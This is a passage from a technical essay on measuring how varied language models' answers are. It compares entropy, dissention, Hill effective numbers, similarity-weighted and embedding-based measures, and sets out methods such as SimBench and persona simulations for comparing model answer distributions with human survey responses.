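One request can belong to several contexts. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should offer a range of treatments, but the facts about drug interactions and the dosage warnings should stay the same. A model might reasonably vary in its moral judgement of "It is wrong to do drugs", but not in what it says about the risk of addiction. A single entropy score for the statement can't separate these two kinds of variation.

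Dhingra also says that different people should get different conversations, but that each person should find the model consistent. By that standard, the split can help judge a score as well as explain it. The coin-tossing model in the first table exposes everyone to both answers, but it may contradict itself when the same person asks twice. The model with a fixed answer in each language is consistent for anyone who uses only one language, but people who ask only in Japanese never see the answer given in English. Both models have a normalised entropy of 0.918.

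A low score can be equally misleading. Dhingra notes that current models tend to put several perspectives into one reply instead of varying from reply to reply. If a model gives the case for and against in every reply, and the researcher classifies all those replies as "neutral", the entropy is 0 even though every user has read both views.

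## Which differences between answers does entropy ignore?

Entropy depends only on how common each answer is, so it ignores which answers a model gives and how much they differ from one another. Other measures can include some of this information, but they require researchers to make extra decisions, such as how similar the answers "Canadian" and "American" are.

### Which answers the model gives

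A list of mostly Americans can have the same entropy as a list of mostly Nigerians, just as 90% agreement has the same entropy as 90% disagreement. With 27 Americans and one person from each of three other countries, the normalised nationality entropy is 0.128. If 27 Nigerians replace the Americans, it is still 0.128, although the list now exposes readers to mostly different people.

Averaging entropy over questions can hide even more, because the average ignores whether answers differ from one question to the next. Suppose one model names only Americans in all 105 professions that Wang and colleagues asked about. A second model also names people from only one country in each profession, but it uses 15 different countries, each for seven professions. Both models have an average entropy of 0. If we count the names from all the professions together, the effective number of nationalities is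 1 for the first model and 15 for the second.

The usual replacements for entropy don't solve this problem, because most of them also use only the share of answers that each option receives. The remedy is to publish those shares.

### How far apart the answers are

Rearranging the shares of answers among the options never changes normalised entropy. Suppose a question has five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model that splits its answers evenly between the two extremes has the same normalised entropy, ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.431, as one that splits them evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree". Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, call this a shortcoming of entropy for such scales.

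William Tastle and Mark Wierman developed a measure called dissention to deal with this. It numbers the options from 1 to 5 and uses each answer's distance from the mean:

dissention = −Σ p log₂(1 − |x − μ|/d)

Here x is the option's number, μ is the mean answer and d is the width of the scale, which is 5 − 1 = 4. (The base-2 logarithm makes the maximum 1.) When the answers are split between the extremes, the mean is 3 and every answer is two steps from it, so

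dissention = −log₂(1 − 2/4) = 1

When they are split between "agree" and "strongly agree", the mean is 4.5 and every answer is half a step from it:

dissention = −log₂(1 − 0.5/4) = 0.193

The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Shares from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (%) | Normalised entropy | Dissention |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 0.431 | 1 |
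| 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 / 50 | 0.431 | 0.193 |
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 1 | 0.566 |
| 10 / 20 / 40 / 20 / 10 | 0.914 | 0.366 |
| 40 / 10 / 0 / 10 / 40 | 0.742 | 0.883 |

Most people would say that the model in the last row is more divided than the one above it. Dissention is also higher for the last row, but entropy is higher for the row above, where the model's answers cluster around "neutral".

With only two options, the measures are identical. If a share p of the answers is "agree", the mean lies 1 − p of the way from "agree" to "disagree". The bracket in the formula is then p for "agree" and 1 − p for "disagree", so the formula gives entropy in bits, which has a maximum of 1 for two options. Wang and colleagues' agreement scores would therefore be the same if they had used dissention, divided by its maximum in the same way, instead of the entropy of all their answers.

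Normalised entropy doesn't depend on where answers lie on a scale, so Fröhling and colleagues use it only for questions whose options have no order, such as a choice of political party. They use dissention for ordered scales, which account for 696 of the 947 questions about attitudes, behaviour and circumstances in their four surveys. They warn that the two scores are not comparable even though both run from 0 to 1, so they rank the two kinds of question separately. For example, an even spread over five options has a normalised entropy of 1 but a dissention of 0.566.

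Dissention assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but respondents may not see them that way. Refusals have no place on the scale, so researchers have to leave them out. The width d must cover the whole scale, including options nobody chose. If we measured it only from "agree" to "strongly agree", d would be 1 and the second row of the table would score 1 instead of 0.193.

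The dissent score for an even spread also depends on the number of options. The documentation for the *dissent* function in Stan, a system for statistical modelling, gives this score as 0.5. That is about right for ten options, but the formula gives 0.57 for five and 0.67 for three.

Dissention still gives the same value to a model that leans towards agreeing and to its mirror image. Tastle and Tastle propose a variant that distinguishes them. It replaces the mean with a fixed point, "strongly agree", doubles the width and subtracts the result from 1. With two options, this variant equals the share of answers that agree, which is 0.9 for a 90/10 split and 0.1 for a 10/90 split. It is therefore useful for measuring how much a model agrees, but it doesn't measure how varied the answers are.

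### How much rare answers count

Nationalities have no order, so dissention doesn't apply to them. We can compare the other measures using two lists from the section on nationality, each of 30 people. List A has 20 Americans, four Britons, two Canadians and one person each from France, Germany, Ireland and Italy. List B has ten Americans, ten Chinese and ten Japanese. List A has a slightly higher normalised entropy, 0.345 against 0.323, although list B looks more international.

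The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σp², is the probability that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) differ. It is 0.529 for list A and 0.667 for list B, which reverses their ranking by entropy. The index is easy to explain and, as the expected three-answer scores showed, easy to estimate. But squaring the shares makes rare answers count for very little. The four people who are each the only one from their country contribute 0.453 of list A's 1.173 nats of entropy, but only 0.004 of its Σp² of 0.471.

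M. O. Hill's family of effective numbers, published in 1973, lets the researcher choose how much rare answers count:

effective number of order q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

At order 0, every answer that occurs counts equally, so the result is the number of different answers. The formula is undefined at order 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches e^H, the effective number used so far. At order 2, it equals 1 ÷ (1 − Gini–Simpson index).

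| Order | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 3 |

List A leads at order 1, but list B overtakes it at about order 1.12. The entropy ranking therefore holds only if rare nationalities get almost exactly the weight that entropy gives them. Publishing the values for orders 0, 1 and 2 together would show this.

Jost argues that order 1 is special because it weights each category exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare categories and higher orders favour common ones. This is a good reason to make order 1 the default, but someone who cares mainly about which people dominate a list could reasonably prefer order 2.

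Researchers already use these numbers for language models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses order 1 to count the different claims that models make about a topic. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) applies orders 0, 1 and 2 to the answers chatbots give when asked to name countries or continents. It finds that less advanced models can give more varied answers than the leading ones.

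### How similar two nationalities are

All the measures applied to the two lists so far treat any two nationalities as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, add a similarity for each pair, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For each answer, let s be its average similarity to an answer drawn at random from the whole set, itself included. At order 1,

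similarity-weighted number = e^(−Σ p ln s)

If different answers have a similarity of 0, s equals p and the result is the ordinary effective number. Any higher similarity lowers the result.

Suppose two nationalities from the same region have a similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs have 0. In list B, s is 1/3 for the Americans. For the Chinese and the Japanese it is 1/3 + (0.5 × 1/3) = 0.5, so

e^((1/3 × 1.099) + (2/3 × 0.693)) = e^0.828 = 2.29

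List A falls from 3.23 to 2.15, below list B. Any within-region similarity above about 0.1 also puts list A behind list B.

We could just as well base similarity on language. The third row of the table gives pairs of mainly English-speaking countries a similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs 0.

| Basis for similarity | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 3 |
| Same region | 2.15 | 2.29 |
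| Both mainly English-speaking | 1.94 | 3 |

List B scores higher by 0.14 in one case and by 1.06 in the other, and we can't tell from the lists which basis is right. Using religion, income or colonial history as the basis would give different results again. Many Chinese and Japanese people would also dispute a researcher's claim that they are half alike.

Leinster and Cobbold expect this objection and reply that "diversity is subjective" because it depends on which characteristics matter to the user. They also argue that leaving similarity out doesn't avoid the problem, since it sets every similarity to 0. In their example, a survey of rainforest butterflies, the canopy has an effective number of 3.7 species at order 2 and the understorey has 3.2 when all species are treated as completely different. When species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the figures become 2.4 and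 2.8. They admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily.

The reply is only partly convincing when applied to people. Researchers can defend a similarity between butterflies by pointing to genes or anatomy, but they have no comparable standard for nationalities. The method is safest for labels that clearly overlap. If "White" and "Caucasian" have a similarity of 1, splitting a group between the two labels doesn't change the score, which removes the problem with free-text ethnicity labels described earlier.

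A method that looks objective can also determine its own result. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, asked OpenAI's image models for a picture of Vienna 30 times each and recorded the main landmark. They calculated the similarity between two landmarks as 1 ÷ (1 + the number of links between them in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts). St Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche, both churches, are three links apart, so their similarity is 0.25. The cathedral and the opera house are four links apart, so theirs is 0.20.

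Accounting for similarity changed which model ranked first. DALL·E 2, the oldest, had the highest ordinary effective number above about order 1, while GPT Image 1.5, the newest, had the highest weighted number above about order 1.5. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi also found that weighting by similarity reduced the highest effective number from 6 to below 3.5, and concluded that the models were considerably less diverse than the ordinary numbers implied. But no two landmarks in the study had a similarity below 0.20, so s was at least 0.20 and the weighted number could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5. Even six equally common landmarks with a similarity of only 0.20 between every pair would count as 3, so much of the fall comes from the similarity formula.

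### Measuring distance with a language program

Wang and colleagues' "perspective diversity" leaves the judgement of similarity to software. They used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The dissimilarity of two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For k answers, the score is

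average dissimilarity over all pairs ÷ largest average for any k different options

With the regional similarities instead of embeddings, the average dissimilarity before division is 0.476 for list A and 0.575 for list B. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this average is Rao's quadratic entropy, which becomes the Gini–Simpson index when every pair of different answers has a dissimilarity of 1.

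Perspective diversity could in principle correct a weakness of reason entropy, which counts a switch between two nearly identical reasons as a full change of answer. But it made little difference, as the two scores never differed by more than 0.026 across the 28 combinations of model and prompting method. GPT-4o's full-persona multilingual answers, for example, scored 0.300 on reason entropy and 0.295 on perspective diversity.

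The definition of the divisor is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues report results for five languages, but there are only four options, so no set of five different options exists. They must have used another maximum that the paper doesn't describe.

The larger uncertainty is what embeddings measure. Two sentences that take opposite sides may get similar embeddings because they share a subject, and rewording a reason may change its embedding. Different programs can also give different results. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* lists many other ways to measure the distance between texts, including word overlap and scores borrowed from machine translation.

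*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows that responses can become more varied by embedding distance without a clear increase in the effective number of ideas. It collected 50 responses from each of 15 models for every combination of topic and prompt. Some prompts told the model to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then pick another. These prompts made the embeddings more varied, and the most common idea's share of responses fell from 39% to between 18% and 20%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which was not statistically significant.

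### The case for keeping entropy

Entropy doesn't require researchers to decide how similar two answers are. As Leinster and Cobbold point out, this amounts to assuming that any two distinct answers are completely different. But everyone who uses entropy makes the same assumption, so two researchers with the same counts and the same divisor will get the same score. With a measure that uses similarities, they may get different scores because they may judge the similarities differently. Entropy is also familiar in many fields, and readers can recalculate it from a short table of shares.

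Its strongest advantage is that it splits cleanly into parts, such as the variation within prompts and between them. The Gini–Simpson index can also be split, but the parts are harder to interpret. Jost gives the example of two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none in common. The same numbers could describe a model's answers to two prompts:

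| | Average within prompts | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 3.912 | 4.605 | 0.693 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The two prompts have 50 answers each and none in common. The entropy difference is ln 2, the most that two equally weighted prompts can produce, but the Gini–Simpson difference is close to 0, which would suggest almost complete agreement. If each prompt had one fixed answer, the entropy difference would still be ln 2, but the Gini–Simpson difference would be 0.5. Similarity-weighted numbers have a comparable limitation, because Leinster and Cobbold's rule for combining groups works only when answers in different groups have nothing in common.

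### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model agree or disagree? | Normalised entropy | The share that agrees |
| Where do its answers fall on an ordered scale? | Dissention | The mean and the share for each option |
| Which of several unordered options does it choose? | Normalised entropy | The share for each option |
| Which nationalities does it name? | Effective numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 | The number of people from each country |
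| How varied are answers whose labels overlap? | Similarity-weighted number | The similarities, and results under at least one other set |
| How varied are free-text answers? | Effective number of ideas, plus average embedding distance | The sorting rules and the embedding program |
| Do different prompts produce different answers? | Entropy, split within and between prompts | The number of answers to each prompt |

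Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose a respectable measure that ranks whichever list they prefer, A or B, first.

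## How should a model's entropy be compared with people's?

Whether a normalised entropy of 0.469 is too low depends on how people answer the same question. On a two-option question, that value corresponds to a 90/10 split, which is far too uniform if people divide evenly and too varied if 99 in 100 of them agree. A fair comparison uses the same wording and options for people and the model, treats refusals the same way, and takes the same number of answers from each. The number of answers matters because small samples have lower entropy on average than the population they come from. For example, a population that splits 60/40 has a normalised entropy of 0.971, but three people drawn at random from it will split two to one only 72% of the time and otherwise all agree. A two-to-one split has a normalised entropy of 0.918 when the divisor is ln 2, and full agreement has an entropy of 0, so the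 expected score for three people is 0.72 × 0.918 = 0.66. A model sampled three times per question is therefore as varied as this population if its scores average 0.66.

### The same entropy, the opposite opinion

Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement and a model agrees 20% of the time. Both have a normalised entropy of 0.722, even though the model usually gives the opposite answer to most people. To detect this difference, we need to measure the distance between the two answer distributions.

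Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, ½ Σ|p − q|. Here it is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, so 60% of the model's answers would have to change to match people's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used earlier to compare prompts, can also compare a model with a population. It is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies, which here is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats.

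| Model's split, when people split 80/20 | Difference in normalised entropy | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.193 |
| 100/0 | 0.722 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| 50/50 | 0.278 | 0.3 | 0.051 |
| 70/30 | 0.159 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

The model whose entropy matches people's is the worst of the four by both distances. The two distances rank the middle two models differently, because Jensen–Shannon adds a large penalty when a model never gives an answer that a fifth of people give.

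A model's answers can have the same entropy as people's answers and still be distributed differently, although a difference in entropy does prove that the distributions differ. For example, if each of five options gets a different share of people's answers, those shares can be arranged among the options in 120 ways. All 120 arrangements have the same entropy, but only one matches people's answers. The number of possible arrangements grows with the number of options.

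### The normalised entropy gap

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference in entropy as one of four measures of how well a model simulates survey respondents. For each question, the paper divides the entropy of people's answers and of the model's answers by ln m, where m is the number of valid options. The normalised entropy gap is the average of |H(model) − H(people)| over the questions, where H is the normalised entropy.

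Taking the absolute value of the difference on each question stops errors from cancelling. If people's entropies on two questions are 0.2 and 0.8 and the model's are 0.8 and 0.2, people and the model both average 0.5, but the mean absolute difference is 0.6.

Identity essentialism is the belief that members of a social category are alike by nature. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that short demographic profiles lead models to answer as if this were true. They divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three groups by socioeconomic status and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer as each person. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart, was −0.02 for the people and 0.19 for the simulated versions.

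Their main experiment simulated 100 members of Understanding Society, a British survey that has interviewed the same people about once a year since 2009. Their method, LifeMem, looks up relevant events from a person's earlier survey answers and trains a small add-on to the model for each person. The table compares LifeMem with simpler methods, giving the entropy gap and then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of people's answers from the model's. Lower is better for both.

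| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.708 / 15.4 | 0.718 / 15.5 | 0.708 / 16.0 |
| Question in one of four languages | 0.476 / 11.7 | 0.535 / 13.2 | 0.473 / 11.0 |
| Demographic profile | 0.497 / 7.2 | 0.462 / 6.8 | 0.433 / 5.3 |
| Profile and five events from other people's lives | 0.454 / 5.6 | 0.405 / 4.7 | 0.371 / 3.8 |
| Profile and five relevant events from the person's own life | 0.399 / 5.3 | 0.341 / 4.3 | 0.307 / 3.6 |
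| LifeMem | 0.374 / 3.5 | 0.266 / 2.0 | 0.293 / 2.7 |

In the first row, the model sees only the question and runs at a temperature of 0, so it gives the same answer for all 100 simulated people. Its entropy is therefore 0, and the gap equals the human entropy, about 0.71.

For Llama, asking in several languages brings the variety of answers slightly closer to people's than a demographic profile does (an entropy gap of 0.476 against 0.497), but the answers match people's opinions less well, with a much larger divergence (11.7 against 7.2). The multilingual method, adapted from Wang, Pan and colleagues' prompts, leaves out the profile and picks Chinese, Spanish, English or Arabic at random for each simulated person. At temperature 0, it can therefore produce at most four different answers to a question, and the randomly chosen language determines which one each simulated person gives.

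The size of the divergences owes a lot to one technical choice. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if people choose an option that the model never does, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues add a billionth of an answer to every count. With 100 answers, an unused option then has a share of 10⁻¹¹. If 10% of people chose it, it adds

0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 10⁻¹¹) = 2.30 nats

Adding a thousandth of an answer instead would reduce this to 0.92. The divergences therefore depend mainly on how many people gave answers that no simulated person gave. Total variation doesn't use such a constant, and it can't exceed 1.

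The human entropy also excludes people who refused to answer or said "don't know". Only 64% of the human responses were valid, compared with about 90% of the models', and the researchers kept only the cases where both were valid.

### How SimBench scores a model

*SimBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the largest comparison of this kind. Its 20 datasets cover participants from more than 130 countries and include national opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. The researchers tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about whole populations and 6,343 about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

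The score measures how much closer a model comes to people's answers than an even guess over the options would:

score = 100 × (1 − model's total variation from people ÷ average total variation of an even guess from people)

A perfect match scores 100, and an even guess scores 0 on average. The divisor is the even guess's distance averaged over the dataset, because its distance on a single question is 0 when people split evenly, and the formula would then divide by zero.

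Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Its average distance from people's answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for an even guess. Putting those two averages into the formula gives 45.1, which is higher than the published score because each dataset has its own divisor. The best base model scored 15.9, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0.

The *SimBench* score doesn't measure how far a model is from an even split, so 40.8 doesn't support the paper's conclusion that even the best model is closer to an even split than to people. Suppose people split 70/30 and a model predicts 82/18. The model is 0.12 from people and an even guess is 0.20 from them, so with 0.20 as the divisor the score is 40. But the model is 0.32 from an even split, much farther than it is from people.

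Sampling noise also keeps scores below 100 when few people answered. Two of the datasets allow questions with as few as ten respondents. If a population is evenly divided, the split among ten of its members differs from 50/50 by an average of 0.123 in total variation. When the divisor is 0.335, the average for the population questions, a model that matched the population's split exactly would average only 63. With 300 respondents, it would average 93.

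The leading models scored best on ordinary opinion questions and often scored worse than a uniform guess on Machiavellianism, conspiracy beliefs and humour. Larger models generally scored higher, but extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with a reasoning budget and 40.8 without one.

Asking about a specific group instead of the whole population lowered the scores of five leading models by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2). The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

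### Does instruction tuning help only when people agree?

*SimBench* uses normalised entropy to measure how much people disagree. It compares 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, grouping the questions by human entropy. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as entropy rose (correlation −0.942) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a 76/24 split. Above that, the base models scored higher.

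The regression published with these results lets us estimate the break-even point for individual models. As human entropy goes from 0 to 1, a base model's distance from people falls by 0.2451 and a tuned model's rises by 0.0997. (The text gives the second figure as 0.11.) At an entropy of 0, the tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B is closer than its base version by 0.3103 − 0.0292 = 0.2811. The two are therefore level when

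entropy = 0.2811 ÷ (0.2451 + 0.0997) = 0.815

For the nine pairs in the regression table, the same calculation gives break-even points from 0.67 (OLMo 2 13B) to 0.86 (Llama 3.1 70B). People's entropy on many survey questions falls near this range. Their average entropy was about 0.71 in Understanding Society and 0.751 in the study by Liu and colleagues.

The correlation seems to describe averages over groups of questions, which hide the differences between individual questions. The regression uses single questions and explains only 17% of the variation in distance, even when it accounts for the dataset and the model.

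Part of the pattern would appear even if base models contained no information about people. Suppose a base model always gives each option equal probability, and a tuned model is always 0.25 away from people's answers. With two options and a divisor of 0.335, the scores would be as follows.

| People's split | Human normalised entropy | Even guesser | Tuned model | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
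| 95/5 | 0.286 | −34 | 25 | 60 |
| 90/10 | 0.469 | −19 | 25 | 45 |
| 75/25 | 0.811 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.971 | 70 | 25 | −45 |
| 50/50 | 1 | 100 | 25 | −75 |

The gain falls steadily and disappears near 0.8, as in the published results, although the tuned model is equally accurate on every question. The even guesser becomes more accurate than the tuned model only because people's answers get closer to an even split. In the census study, base models gave nearly even answers once the researchers averaged over option orders. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an even guesser's distance on two-option questions falls by 0.5 as human entropy goes from 0 to 1, about twice the fall in the real base models, and the real tuned models did become less accurate on contested questions.

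### Two methods of measurement

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the researchers read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the tuned models to write percentages. They had good reason to do this, because every tuned model they checked did much worse when they used its letter probabilities, often scoring far below 0. But the difference between a base model and its tuned version therefore combines the effect of tuning with the effect of changing the method.

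This matters most for the attempt to explain the pattern. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate quantity and a part that doesn't. Their intermediate quantity was the normalised entropy of the model's output. Tuning lowered it by 0.11, and each additional unit of output entropy went with 15.60 more points, so the part that passes through entropy is

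−0.11 × 15.60 = −1.72 points

The published figure, −1.74, presumably comes from unrounded coefficients. The remaining effect was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72. The researchers attribute the positive part mainly to better instruction-following and the negative part to tuning making answers less varied.

However, "output entropy" is calculated from letter probabilities for the base models and from written percentages for the tuned ones. Liu and colleagues found that written percentages can have much higher entropy than letter probabilities from the same model, so tuning may have reduced letter entropy by far more than 0.11. Part of the +6.46-point gain may also come from asking for percentages.

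The analysis also assumes that extra output entropy has the same effect on the match with people's answers for every question. More entropy improves the match when people are evenly divided, but worsens it when they are nearly unanimous and the model already favours their answer. The explanation holds only if the harm from tuning occurs on contested questions, and one average slope can't show whether it does.

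### Is preference training to blame?

*SimBench* offers a theoretical reason for the pattern. Training on ordinary text minimises the divergence of the text from the model, which becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to something people write. The model has to cover every common answer. Reinforcement learning from human preferences minimises the reverse, the divergence of the model from a target that favours highly rated answers. A model can keep that divergence fairly low by concentrating on one good answer and ignoring the others.

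The direction of the divergence matters only when the model can't match its target exactly, because the divergence is 0 in both directions for an exact match. An exact match is easy with two answers, so any narrowing must then come from the target itself. In the usual form of this training, the target multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(d/b), where d is the difference in their rewards and b is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If raters reward both answers equally, the odds don't change. If a model starts at 60/40 and d is twice b, the odds become 1.5 × e² = 11.1 to 1, or a 92/8 split, and the normalised entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.41.

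The theory is also about the replies a model tends to give, whereas the tuned models in *SimBench* wrote percentages. A model can spread percentages over many options even when its own replies are all the same.

*SimBench* includes versions of the OLMo 2 models from successive stages of training, which allows a partial test. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies and, like training on ordinary text, penalises it for giving low probability to any reply in the examples. The next stage, DPO, trains the model on human or AI preferences.

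| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 |

All three models' scores fell during fine-tuning, the imitation stage, where the theory predicts no loss of variety, but the answer format also changed there from letters to percentages. Comparing the fine-tuned and DPO versions avoids this problem because both wrote percentages. DPO, the preference training stage, raised the score by 30 points for the 13B model and 8.5 for the 32B model, and lowered it by 8.3 for the smallest. These are averages over all questions, so preference training may still have lowered scores on contested ones, but they aren't evidence that it makes models worse at predicting people in general.

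*SimBench* also uses a consistent method to compare Centaur with its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, which Binz and colleagues trained further on the results of psychology experiments to make Centaur. It reads letter probabilities for both models. Centaur scored 8.5 and the base model 1.2. A smaller version, Minitaur, scored 14.5, compared with 4.1 for its own base model. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 70B scored 16.6 when it gave its answers as written percentages. Training on human choices evidently helps with new questions, and *SimBench* reports that it does so without losing accuracy on the contested ones.

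### Personas on contested questions

Fröhling and colleagues measured human disagreement to find out when personas help. They took the ten questions with the least varied answers and the ten with the most varied from each of four American and German surveys, measuring variation with entropy for unordered options and dissention for ordered ones. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered once for every survey participant, using a persona that described the participant through five of their other survey answers. The models also answered the same number of times without a persona for comparison.

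When the models were given personas, the distribution of their answers was closer to people's on contested questions than on consensus ones, and the reverse was true without personas. Personas still gave better results overall, so this finding isn't a reason to avoid them on questions where people agree.

This seems to contradict *SimBench*, where tuned models did worse on contested questions. But in *SimBench* a model gives one set of percentages for a whole group, while Fröhling and colleagues count thousands of single answers. Without a persona, a tuned model tends to repeat the same answer, and the variety comes from the personas.

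Fröhling and colleagues suggest that relevant attributes let the model reproduce real variation between people. The distances alone can't establish this, because they compare only the overall share of each answer. Suppose a model with no persona always agrees. Its total variation distance from people is 0.05 when they split 95/5 and 0.45 when they split 55/45. Now suppose that personas make the model agree 60% of the time on every question, regardless of what each person thinks. The distances become 0.35 and 0.05. The larger distance is now on the question where people mostly agree, and the average falls from 0.25 to 0.20, even though the personas carry no information about anyone's views.

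Personas worked best when Fröhling and colleagues chose the five attributes most strongly correlated with the survey answers, and less well when the language model chose the attributes. This is better evidence that personas do more than add random variety, because otherwise the choice of attributes should have mattered less.

The control in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment separates the two effects more directly. They added five events to a profile, either relevant ones from the person's own life or ones from other people's lives. Other people's events gave 84% to 87% of the improvement in divergence that the person's own events gave, and 44% to 49% of the improvement in the entropy gap. Most of the better match to the population therefore came from more varied prompts. A study that claims to simulate individuals should also report how often the model gives the same answer as the person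 it is imitating.

For practical use, Fröhling and colleagues recommend simulating answers to questions on which people disagree. Identifying those questions requires some human answers, which earlier surveys on the same subject can supply if opinion hasn't changed since.

### Newer models and differences between societies

The *SimBench* models date from April 2025 or earlier, and those in the persona experiments are small. For the leading commercial models, the best evidence is still Rai and colleagues' finding that models' ratings of emotional strength varied less than people's. Such differences are easier to picture as effective numbers. On a seven-point scale, a normalised entropy of 1 means all seven points are used equally, while 0.7 is equivalent to using 7^0.7 = 3.9 points equally.

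*From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, the study of simulated attitudes to retirement, gives log₂ 7 as 1.95 instead of 2.81, which leaves it unclear whether its entropies are in bits or nats. Dividing the simulated entropy by the human one avoids this problem if both were calculated in the same unit, because the ratio is the same in bits and nats. Subtracting one from the other does not avoid it. A simulated entropy 0.5 below the human one is a normalised gap of 0.5 ÷ 2.81 = 0.18 if the entropies are in bits and 0.5 ÷ 1.95 = 0.26 if they are in nats.

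Comparing entropy within each society can miss a model's errors about differences between societies. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another approve of a behaviour, and a model predicts 70% for both. The entropy gap is 0 in each country, but the model's predictions miss the difference of 40 percentage points between the countries, and its total variation distance from people in the second country is 0.4. The 2026 study of everyday norms mentioned earlier found that models made this kind of error, underestimating how much norms vary between societies.

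Wang, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite error, with simulated groups too far apart. The two studies used different tasks: one asked models about a society's norms, and the other had a model answer as thousands of individuals. To find out which error a model makes, a researcher has to compare its answers with people's separately for each group, then compare how far apart the groups are in the model's answers and in people's.
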